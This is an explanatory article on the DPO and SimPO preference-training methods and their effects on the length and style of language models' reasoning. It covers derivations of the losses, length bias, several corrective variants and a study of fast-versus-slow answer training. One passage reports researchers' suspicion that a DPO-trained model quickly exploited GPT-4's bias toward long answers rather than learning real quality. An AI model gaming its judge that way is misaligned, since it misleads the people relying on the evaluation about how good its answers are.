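# How DPO and SimPO change the length, caution and structure of language models' reasoning

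## What are DPO and SimPO, and what part of a model's reasoning can they change?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO) are methods for adjusting a language model after its main training. Both use pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled as better, and make the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Their inventors tested them mainly on chat, summaries and similar writing tasks. Other researchers have since used them to change how models reason in writing, including how long a model works on a problem and how often it rechecks the result. Most public experiments of this kind use small open models and mathematics problems.

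A language model writes one token at a time. A token is roughly a short word or part of one, and researchers count the length of a response in tokens. The reasoning that a model writes out before or with its answer is called its chain of thought. Suppose a user asks for the sum of 38 and 47. One response adds the tens, adds the units and gives 85, all in about 40 tokens. Another does the same, then repeats the addition in columns, checks it by subtraction, raises the possibility of a trick question and gives the same correct answer after 900 tokens.

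Long responses of this kind are typical of reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the length to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The models learn to split a problem into parts and to verify earlier steps, which helps on hard problems but wastes tokens on easy ones. Spending many more tokens than a question needs is called overthinking. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) reproduces a response in which QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, worked out 2 + 3 in 13 solution rounds. A solution round is a stretch of a chain of thought that reaches an explicit answer;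 later rounds recheck or redo it.

The prompt about 38 and 47 and its two responses form a preference pair, with the 40-token response marked as chosen and the 900-token response marked as rejected. A developer who wanted the model to do more checking could reverse the labels. Supervised fine-tuning, the simpler alternative, trains a model to imitate given responses, so it would use only the 40-token response.

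### From human feedback to DPO

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes as three phases. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example responses. The model then writes two responses to each of many prompts, people pick the one they prefer, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred responses higher. In the last phase, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data and because the language model might otherwise settle on a handful of high-scoring answers.

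The procedure takes a lot of computation because it involves several models and requires new text throughout training. It also depends heavily on the reward model. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a reliable reward model is hard to train, and a poor one can greatly affect what the policy learns. DPO uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It needs a fixed set of preference pairs and a loss, a number that training reduces.

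### Deriving the DPO loss

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

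The last phase of RLHF looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward. The second term is the penalty, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a higher $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

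Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The products no longer add up to 1, so they need dividing by their total, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. This gives a proper distribution:

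$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The remaining quantity to minimise is the KL divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$, a term that does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model with every response reweighted by its reward.

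Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues instead took logarithms and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)+\log Z(x)\big]$$

The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choice, published in 1952 and useful for sports teams as much as for texts. It gives each option a score and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

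$$p(y_w\succ y_l\,|\,x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. When the expression for the reward goes into this formula, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both scores, because it depends only on the prompt, and the subtraction removes it. The quantity that nobody could compute is gone. Putting the policy in training in the place of $\pi^*$, and asking it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

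$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big],\qquad \hat r_i=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)\big]$$

The subscript $i$ stands for $w$ or $l$, and $\hat r_i$ is the implicit reward, the score that the loss assigns to a response using the policy's own probabilities. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the chosen response in each pair has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. Each training step then pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with the strongest push on pairs where the rejected response has the higher implicit reward. A method that raised one probability and lowered the other without this weighting produced summaries that broke down into a single repeated word.

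Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summaries. They tested DPO with models of up to 6 billion parameters on film-review text, summaries of forum posts and single-turn dialogue, none of which required a long chain of thought. On the summaries, DPO's output beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 57% for the standard reinforcement learning method at its best setting.

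### SimPO and its three changes

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, started from a mismatch. DPO scores a response by how far its probability has moved from the reference model's, but a finished model generates text from its own probabilities alone. A response can therefore win under DPO's score and still be the less likely of the two per token. This happened in almost half of the training pairs that DPO had ranked correctly. Their loss drops the comparison:

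$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w-a_l)-\gamma\big)\big],\qquad a_i=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{|y_i|}$$

Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the two responses, and no reference model appears. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saved by omitting it at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues measured a more modest gain on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with about 20% less running time and 10% less peak memory per processor than DPO. They add that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if programmers ran the reference model separately beforehand, which is not standard practice.

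SimPO also applies length normalisation, dividing each log-probability by $|y|$, the number of tokens in the response. Its implicit reward is therefore an average per token, while DPO's is a sum over the whole response. This difference affects how each method treats long and short answers.

The last change is the target margin $\gamma$, the amount by which the chosen response's implicit reward must exceed the rejected one's for a pair to reach 50%. In DPO, the two rewards only need to be equal. In one published setting, $\beta = 2.0$ and $\gamma = 1.0$, so the chosen response needs an average log-probability 0.5 higher than the rejected one, which makes its typical token about 1.65 times as probable. Removing the margin cut one Mistral model's win rate on a chat benchmark from 21.5% to 16.8%, although a second Mistral model lost only about a point. As $\gamma$ rose, the implicit reward ranked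 more held-out pairs correctly, but text quality first improved and then fell.

In DPO, $\beta$ comes from the penalty and controls how far the model moves from the reference model, while in SimPO it only scales the difference between two averages. Meng and colleagues used values of 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO and tried 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO. These values are not comparable, because SimPO's $\beta$ multiplies a per-token average and DPO's multiplies a sum over the response.

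The DPO loss penalizes drift from the reference model through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. SimPO has no reference model, so nothing in its loss stops the policy from drifting. Meng and colleagues still measured a fairly small KL divergence, which they attribute to low learning rates, varied training data and the general robustness of large models. They saw no collapse with proper tuning, but they accept that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

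### Where preference pairs come from

In *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) define preference data as responses that developers either sample from the reference model or collect through human annotation. The label is separate from the responses and can come from several places.

- **People.** Rafailov and colleagues used a public set of 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a record of which one a person preferred.
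- **Another model.** A stronger language model can compare two responses against written criteria, or write the chosen response itself. Smaller specialised models can also do the scoring. For their instruction-tuned models, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the model that they were about to train, scored them with a ranking model, and kept the best and the worst. A better ranking model gave significantly better results.
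- **A rule.** Hong and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each mathematics problem and kept only the problems that the model solved all 16 times. The shortest response became the chosen one and the longest the rejected one.

Rules suit research on length particularly well because an answer key and a token count are enough to label the pairs, and no judge has to decide which chain of thought is better. Both responses also come from the model itself, so it is certain to be able to write the chosen one, which isn't guaranteed when pairs come from elsewhere. When Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable starting model for a dataset, they first fine-tuned one on the chosen responses to make it more likely to produce them.

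### Why the losses suit changes of length and style

The formula for $\pi^*$ shows what DPO aims at. For any two responses, the odds after training are the odds before training times a factor that depends on the rewards:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose the reference model writes the 900-token response five times as often as the 40-token one, and the short response earns 0.3 more reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, this difference multiplies the short response's frequency relative to the long one by about 20, making it four times as frequent. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is only 1.8, and the long response remains more common. Both calculations start from the reference model's probabilities, so a response with zero probability would stay at zero whatever its reward. The result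 that DPO can represent any set of preferences therefore assumes that no response has zero probability. Language models meet that condition in theory, but a correct proof that a model would produce once in a billion attempts will almost certainly not appear among 16 samples, so pairs built from those samples would not contain it.

SimPO has no such formula because it has no reference model. But it starts from the same kind of trained model and, at the learning rates Meng and colleagues recommend, ends up close to it. The same expectation is therefore reasonable for SimPO, though it is based on measurement rather than a derivation.

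Reasoning models can often reach a correct answer in far fewer tokens than they typically use. Hong and colleagues took two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and sorted each model's 16 responses to each problem by length. Accuracy held steady across the shorter responses and fell only among the longer ones. They report over 90% accuracy at about 2,200 tokens on problems where the average response took 7,000. They acknowledge that the fall among long responses does not prove that length causes mistakes, since models write more when a problem gives them trouble. Because the models already produce short correct solutions, training with a preference loss only has to make them more common. The result comes from mathematics problems that these models mostly solve, so it may not carry over to problems at the edge of a model's ability.

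Teaching a model to answer correctly is harder than changing the length of its responses. Both losses depend only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, which can widen even as both become less probable. Researchers call it likelihood displacement when the chosen response becomes less probable. Meng and colleagues saw grade-school mathematics scores drop after most forms of preference training and suspect a similar effect, though they trained on general chat data and list other possible causes. They also point to earlier work on pairs in which a single token separates the right answer from the wrong one, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5. Almost all the text in such a pair is identical, so the model has little difference to learn from, whereas a 40-token response and a 900-token response differ nearly everywhere.

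The preference label applies to the whole response, including the chain of thought, and does not show which steps led to it. Training therefore favours the traits that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones across many pairs. If the chosen responses are shorter and contain fewer checks, the model will probably learn both traits.

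## Why do DPO and SimPO change the length of answers at all?

Preference training changes the length of a model's answers for two reasons. In many datasets the chosen responses are longer or shorter, on average, than the rejected ones, and the model learns this difference. The loss can also depend directly on length, because it sums or averages a quantity over every token. Researchers worked out much of this in 2024 on chat and summarisation data, before long chains of thought became common in open models. The arithmetic also applies to reasoning, but the measured changes in length may not.

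### Length in the preference pairs

A language model finishes an answer by generating an end marker, a token at which the software stops. The length of its answers therefore depends on how probable the marker is at each point. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 1,000, training raises the probability of the marker where the short response ended and lowers the probability of the tokens that continued the long one. Neither loss needs an explicit length term to have this effect. If the shortest response is always chosen and the longest rejected, as in the rule Hong and colleagues used, every pair pushes the model toward shorter answers.

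Human preferences in chat data slightly favour longer responses. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) examined two public datasets. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The researchers trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on each dataset with DPO and sampled 256 answers. These averaged about twice the length of the responses in the data.

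The chosen responses were only 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones, so imitating them would not double the length of answers. Within the first tenth of the first pass through the dialogue data, answers had grown to almost twice the starting model's length and the win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, had peaked. Further training made answers longer and moved the model further from the reference model without improving the win rate. Park and colleagues suspect that the model quickly exploited GPT-4's bias toward long answers and failed to learn subtler signs of quality. Lower values of $\beta$, which tie the model less closely to the reference model, gave longer answers.

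### Length in the DPO loss

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, write out the margin, the difference between the two implicit rewards, token by token:

$$\Delta_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t)}-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t)}$$

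Here $y^t$ is the token at position $t$, so a response contributes as many terms as it has tokens.

Suppose a preference pair has a chosen response of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 1,000, and training raises the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.01 and lowers that of each rejected token by 0.01. The chosen response's log-probability rises by 200 × 0.01 = 2, and the rejected one's falls by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's margin grows by 0.1 × (2 + 10) = 1.2, which raises the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred from 50% to 77%. The rejected response contributes five sixths of the margin's growth because it has five times as many tokens.

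SimPO divides each sum by the number of tokens, so the chosen response's average rises by 0.01 and the rejected response's average falls by 0.01. With $\beta = 2$, the margin grows by 2 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.04, half of it from each response. For the margin to grow by 1.2, as it did with DPO, every token's log-probability would have to change by 0.3.

If the labels are swapped, so that the 1,000-token response is the chosen one, DPO's margin again grows by 1.2 and the long response again supplies five sixths of that growth, but this time by becoming more probable. Raising the probability of a long response makes the model more likely to write long answers of that kind. Lowering it doesn't favour short answers in the same way, because the lost probability can go to other long answers as easily as to short ones. Training on equal numbers of both kinds of pair would therefore push the model more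 directly towards long answers than towards short ones. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) traces DPO's verbosity mainly to this asymmetry.

The sum over tokens also distorts the margin in a second way. Suppose that every token in both responses became more probable by 0.01, a change that favours neither response. DPO's margin would rise by 0.8 if the chosen response were the long one and fall by 0.8 if it were the short one. SimPO's margin would not change. Lu and colleagues say that DPO therefore overestimates the reward for long chosen responses and underestimates it for short ones. The signs reverse if all the tokens become less probable, as can happen under likelihood displacement, so the distortion does not always favour longer responses.

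Their main experiment separated the effect of the loss from that of the data. From UltraFeedback, a public set of 61,000 chat pairs, they drew two subsets of 27,000 pairs each. The chosen response was always the longer one in the first subset and the shorter one in the second. They trained Tulu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on each subset and averaged its scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. The starting model averaged 49.7. DPO raised the average to 51.0 when trained on pairs with longer chosen responses and lowered it to 40.6 when trained on pairs with shorter ones. Most of the drop was in instruction-following, where the score fell from 37.2 to 6.0.

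The two subsets contain different prompts and responses, so this gap alone does not prove that the loss caused it. But when Lu and colleagues changed only the loss, training on the second subset with a version of DPO that counts the same number of tokens from each response, the average was 49.7. This is directly relevant to attempts to shorten reasoning, which also use pairs with shorter chosen responses, although in those pairs both responses usually come from the model itself and reach the correct answer.

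Park and colleagues also measured how DPO's implicit reward varies with length. The two had little or no correlation on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the implicit reward on answers that the trained models wrote themselves. They conclude that the bias appears when the model moves beyond its training data. However, some of the correlation may be arithmetic. A model tends to write answers that training made more probable, so their tokens add to the implicit reward on average, and longer answers have more tokens.

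### Length-regularised DPO and the sign of its extra term

The most direct repair is to charge the model for length. Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the objective from which DPO starts, where $\alpha$ is the price of one token. The best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\alpha|y|}{\beta}\Big)$$

Solving for the reward as before gives

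$$r(x,y)=\alpha|y|+\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)+\log Z(x)\big]$$

The length term changes sign when it crosses to the other side of the equation. In the Bradley–Terry formula $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels again, and the loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

The penalty has a plus sign because it works by giving credit to long chosen responses. The reward $r$ stands for what people preferred, and part of their preference for a long response may be a preference for its length. The extra term accounts for that part, so the policy has less left to learn from the pair. With a minus sign, the policy would have to favour a long chosen response more strongly to reach the same loss, and its answers would grow.

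The extra term gives more weight to pairs whose chosen response is shorter than the rejected one. At the start of training, when both implicit rewards are zero, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair with a chosen response of 80 tokens and a rejected one of 120 has an extra term of −0.4 and a weight of 0.60. If the labels are swapped, the term is +0.4 and the weight is 0.40.

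The same $\alpha$ has a much larger effect when the two responses differ by hundreds of tokens. If the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 1,000, the extra term is −8 and the weight is 0.9997. If the longer response is preferred instead, the weight is 0.0003 and the pair has almost no influence. Park and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ from 0.005 to 0.1 on dialogue and from 0.05 to 0.5 on the Reddit summaries, which vary much less in length. For a gap of 800 tokens to matter as much as the 40-token gap did, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.0005. Anyone applying this loss to chains of thought would therefore need to choose a new $\alpha$.

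In tests, length-regularised DPO kept answers much closer to the starting model's length, though still slightly longer. Among runs with the same average length, the regularised models beat ordinary DPO's win rate by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. The tests covered only one model size and two datasets.

Repeated training makes the problem worse. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds. From the second round on, the latest model wrote new pairs of answers, which a reward model labelled, and also served as the new reference model. Each round therefore started from any length gained in the previous one. Without a length penalty, answers after the third round were about four times as long as the original model's and nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. With a penalty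 of $\alpha = 0.02$ from the second round on, answers stayed close to GPT-4's length, and the win rate corrected for length rose from 45.5% to 50.5%. Their loss has the same plus sign.

### SamPO and LD-DPO

SamPO, the version of DPO that Lu and colleagues used in the experiment on short chosen responses, removes the imbalance by sampling. It takes the length of the shorter response, $m=\min(|y_w|,|y_l|)$, picks $m$ tokens at random from each response and adds up only those:

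$$\Delta_{\text{SamPO}}=\beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t)}-\beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t)},\qquad |S_w|=|S_l|=m$$

In the worked example, SamPO counts all 200 tokens of the short response and 200 of the long one's 1,000. The margin grows by 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4, with half from each response. The researchers also tried dividing each of DPO's sums by its own length and multiplying both by the average length of the pair. The margin would then grow by 1.2, again with half from each response. But averaging smooths out the differences between tokens, and this method scored lower than sampling in their tests.

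SamPO's effect on length varied. Tulu 2's answers averaged 262 tokens before training, 372 after DPO and 339 after SamPO. If SamPO removes all of the loss's dependence on length, that dependence explains only about a third of the increase, and the rest must have other causes, such as the content of the pairs. With Pythia on the dialogue data, answers averaged 113 tokens after SamPO and 250 after DPO. On the Reddit summaries, SamPO's answers were longer, averaging 70 tokens to DPO's 54. In the largest test, which used a model with 72 billion parameters, human graders accepted 84% of SamPO's answers to logic and mathematics questions, 73% of DPO's and 70% of the starting model's.

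LD-DPO, the method that *Length Desensitization* proposes, keeps every token but discounts those beyond the length of the shorter response. It replaces the policy's log-probability with

$$\log\hat\pi_\theta(y|x)=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log\pi_\theta(y^t)+\lambda\sum_{t=m+1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y^t),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, and with $\lambda = 0$ the extra tokens are ignored. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the long response in the example contributes 2 from its first 200 tokens and 4 from the other 800, while the short response contributes 2. The margin grows by 0.1 × (2 + 6) = 0.8, and three quarters of that growth comes from the long response.

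Length matters in DPO because a long response's log-probability is a sum with more terms, as in the worked example. Liu and colleagues give a different reason in their mathematical argument for LD-DPO. They differentiate DPO's loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and find that the less probable response has the larger derivative. Since long responses are less probable, they conclude that long responses have more influence on training. This step is weak because training adjusts the model's parameters, and the resulting change in a probability is proportional to the probability itself, which cancels the difference. The gradient that Meng and colleagues derive for DPO has the same multiplier on the log-probability terms of both responses.

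The experiments do not depend on that step. The LD-DPO paper reports on six models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark of 805 questions. The table gives the average length of their answers in tokens.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Length-regularised DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220 | 266 | 198 | 259 | 208 | 246 |
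| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 461 | 484 | 449 | 471 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 167 | 235 | 155 | 200 | 144 | 194 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 326 | 393 | 318 | 368 | 308 | 374 |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173 | 204 | 168 | 187 | 155 | 181 |
| Qwen2 7B, instruct | 373 | 437 | 365 | 399 | 356 | 430 |

DPO lengthened the answers of all six models, by between 8% and 41%. LD-DPO brought every model slightly below its starting length and also had the best win rates after correction for length. The comparison favours LD-DPO somewhat, because its developers tried ten values of $\lambda$ but only one setting each for length-regularised DPO and SimPO. How much DPO lengthens answers also depends on the set-up. The SamPO experiments used the same benchmark and training data, but Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote 421 tokens before DPO and 422 after it. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the model's extensive earlier training.

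Another test on the same Llama model applied the discount to only one response in each pair. Discounting only chosen responses cut the average from 393 tokens to 352, and discounting only rejected ones cut it to 351. These nearly equal effects fit poorly with the claim that long chosen responses are the main source of verbosity. The best $\lambda$ was 0.3 for Llama 2 Chat, 0.5 for Llama 3 Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 Instruct. Liu and colleagues infer that more capable models are less sensitive to length, but they base this on very few models.

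SamPO and LD-DPO are designed to keep the loss from favouring long or short responses, which could be a drawback for a developer who wants shorter reasoning. If a rejected chain of thought reaches the answer early and then rechecks it several times, the developer wants the model to stop writing the rechecks. LD-DPO would give less weight to many of those tokens because they come late in the text. Length-regularised DPO suits this developer better because it favours short responses.

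### What SimPO's averaging removes and what it leaves

Length normalisation stops the implicit reward from scaling with response length. If every token's log-probability moves by 0.01 in the right direction, SimPO's margin grows by 0.04 whether the two responses have 200 tokens each or 1,000. DPO's margin grows by 0.4 at 200 tokens each and by 2.0 at 1,000.

SimPO needs to divide by length more than DPO does, because it has no reference model. Suppose a model's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5. A 200-token response then has a total of −100, and a 1,000-token response has a total of −500. In DPO, the reference model starts with the same totals, so subtracting them leaves zero for both responses. Without a reference model or an average, a long chosen response would start with a total 400 lower than a short rejected one, and training would have to inflate the probabilities of long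 texts to close the gap. When Meng and colleagues removed the normalisation, their models produced long, repetitive text, and the length-corrected win rate of one Mistral model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

Even with averaging, the model learns any length preference that the pairs contain. If the short response is always the chosen one, SimPO makes its early end marker more probable along with its other tokens, and the model learns to stop sooner. It learns to continue if the long response is usually chosen. In the table, SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's for all six models but still longer than the starting models' answers.

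Meng and colleagues claim that SimPO does not significantly lengthen answers compared with either the starting model or DPO. Their measurements support this for only one of their four main set-ups. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO doubled the length of answers from a Mistral base model, while DPO lengthened them by 62%. SimPO's answers were also 21% longer than DPO's for Mistral Instruct and 13% longer for a Llama 3 base model. They were shorter only for Llama 3 Instruct, by 3%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, the researchers report an increase of around 5% over DPO, but the individual results range from 5% shorter to 25% longer.

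They offer two other kinds of evidence. First, they report that correcting for length raises SimPO's win rate, which would mean that long answers did not inflate it. The correction does raise the win rate in three of the set-ups, but for Mistral Instruct it lowers it from 34.8% to 32.1%. Second, they measure the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability on held-out data, where 1 would mean that longer responses always have the higher average. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, which is close to the starting model's.

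The correlation supports the narrower claim that normalisation weakens the link between length and probability, but it does not predict how long a model's answers will be. Meng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that DPO had a higher correlation than SimPO but produced answers of similar length or slightly shorter. Removing the normalisation lengthened the Mistral base model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 by 26% but shortened Mistral Instruct's by 6%. SimPO's correlation of 0.34 also means that longer responses still tend to have a higher average log probability, which SimPO uses as its implicit reward. That reward therefore still depends on length, though less than DPO's does.

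Averaging can also push too far towards short answers. DPO pushes every token in a pair equally, but SimPO divides the push on each token by the length of its response, so a token in a 200-token response receives five times the push of one in a 1,000-token response. The worked example assumed that every token moves equally, but in practice the short response's tokens would tend to move further. This may help to explain why Pythia's answers shrank to an average of 15 tokens when Lu and colleagues trained it with SimPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, even though the chosen responses in that data are slightly longer on average than the rejected ones. The model answered one request with only "Sure!", where the dataset's preferred reply offered to send some links. GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO-trained model's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time.

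## What happens when a model is trained to prefer fast or slow answers?

Training a small open model to prefer slow, analytical answers tends to raise its scores on arithmetic and lower them on common-sense questions. Training it to prefer fast, intuitive answers tends to do the opposite. Most of the evidence comes from *Reasoning on a Spectrum* by Ziabari and colleagues (2025), who trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct in both directions, with DPO and with SimPO. The slow and fast answers in their preference pairs had almost the same average length, so the training did little to reward length directly, yet the models trained on slow answers wrote more.

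### Fast and slow thinking in people and models

Dual-process theory divides human thinking into a fast, intuitive kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). According to LessWrong's *Dual Process Theory (System 1 & System 2)*, a reference page on an online forum, the psychologist Keith Stanovich coined these names after noticing that researchers in several branches of psychology were drawing similar distinctions, often unaware of one another's work. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the names popular. In one version of the theory, the defining difference is that only System 2 needs working memory.

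Researchers apply the terms System 1 and System 2 to language models differently. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, likens ordinary language models to System 1, because they rely on quick rules of thumb, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to System 2. Ziabari and colleagues instead trained each of their ordinary models towards one of the two styles. By the survey's definition, even the models they trained towards System 2 would probably count as System 1.

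The comparison with fast and slow thinking in people is loose. *Computational models of dual system reasoning* (Purcell, Beucler and colleagues, 2025) describes dual-system accounts as "largely verbal and underspecified", and says that existing computational models deal poorly with how and when deliberation starts. Such theories therefore give little guidance on when a language model ought to deliberate. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) also reports that reasoning models use more tokens when they get a problem wrong than when they get the same problem right, whereas people spend less time when they go wrong.

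### The questions and their two answers

The dataset has 2,000 questions about ten cognitive heuristics, mental shortcuts that can bias judgement. They include anchoring (relying too much on the first piece of information), the halo effect (letting one good impression affect how you judge everything else) and the bandwagon effect (believing something because many others do). An expert wrote ten sample questions with a fast and a slow answer to each. One question is whether you need to double-check your work after a mistake. The fast answer is "I am usually careful, so one mistake doesn't mean I'll make another." The slow answer is "I will double-check my work to make sure I don't repeat the mistake."

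The researchers gave a language model these samples and definitions of the heuristics, and had it write the rest. Experts then checked the results, and an automated analysis sorted the questions into 150 topics. The samples have at least one flaw. The same question about a seafood restaurant, with the same two answers, appears under the availability heuristic, confirmation bias and the planning fallacy, but it does not illustrate the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. This may be a printing error, and it does not show that other questions are flawed in the same way.

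Answers in the finished dataset are longer than the expert's. One question is whether a fasting diet is effective. The fast answer is yes, because celebrities and influencers follow the diet and look great, and it would not be so popular if it failed. The slow answer is that effectiveness depends on scientific evidence, a person's health and whether they can keep the diet up, and that losing weight quickly may mean missing out on nutrients.

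Ziabari and colleagues describe both kinds of answer as valid, but the fast answer in this pair is a poor argument because the instructions asked for fast answers that rely on the heuristic. The dataset includes little fast thinking that is correct, such as a doctor's accurate first impression. A model trained to prefer the fast answers therefore learns to prefer some bad reasoning as well as a quick manner. None of the printed examples involves a calculation, so any change in the model's arithmetic comes from a manner of answering that it learned on questions about diets, jobs and restaurants.

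Slow answers would normally be longer, which would have mixed the effect of style with the effect of length. When the two answers to a question differed by more than 15 tokens, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite them to similar lengths without changing their content. Afterwards the two kinds of answer averaged 82.19 and 83.93 tokens. The printed results of the study's statistical test of equal length imply a gap of about 0.3 tokens, which doesn't match the 1.7-token gap between these averages, but both gaps are small. Fast and slow answers in this dataset therefore take about the same number of tokens to generate, and the labels refer only to their style.

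### Training and testing

The researchers used 80% of the questions for training and kept 20% for validation. To make a fast-trained model, they marked the fast answers as chosen and the slow ones as rejected. For a slow-trained model, they swapped the labels. They trained each of the two starting models with each of the two methods in each direction, which gave eight trained models. They used LoRA, a common way to save memory that freezes the original parameters and adjusts only a small set of added ones.

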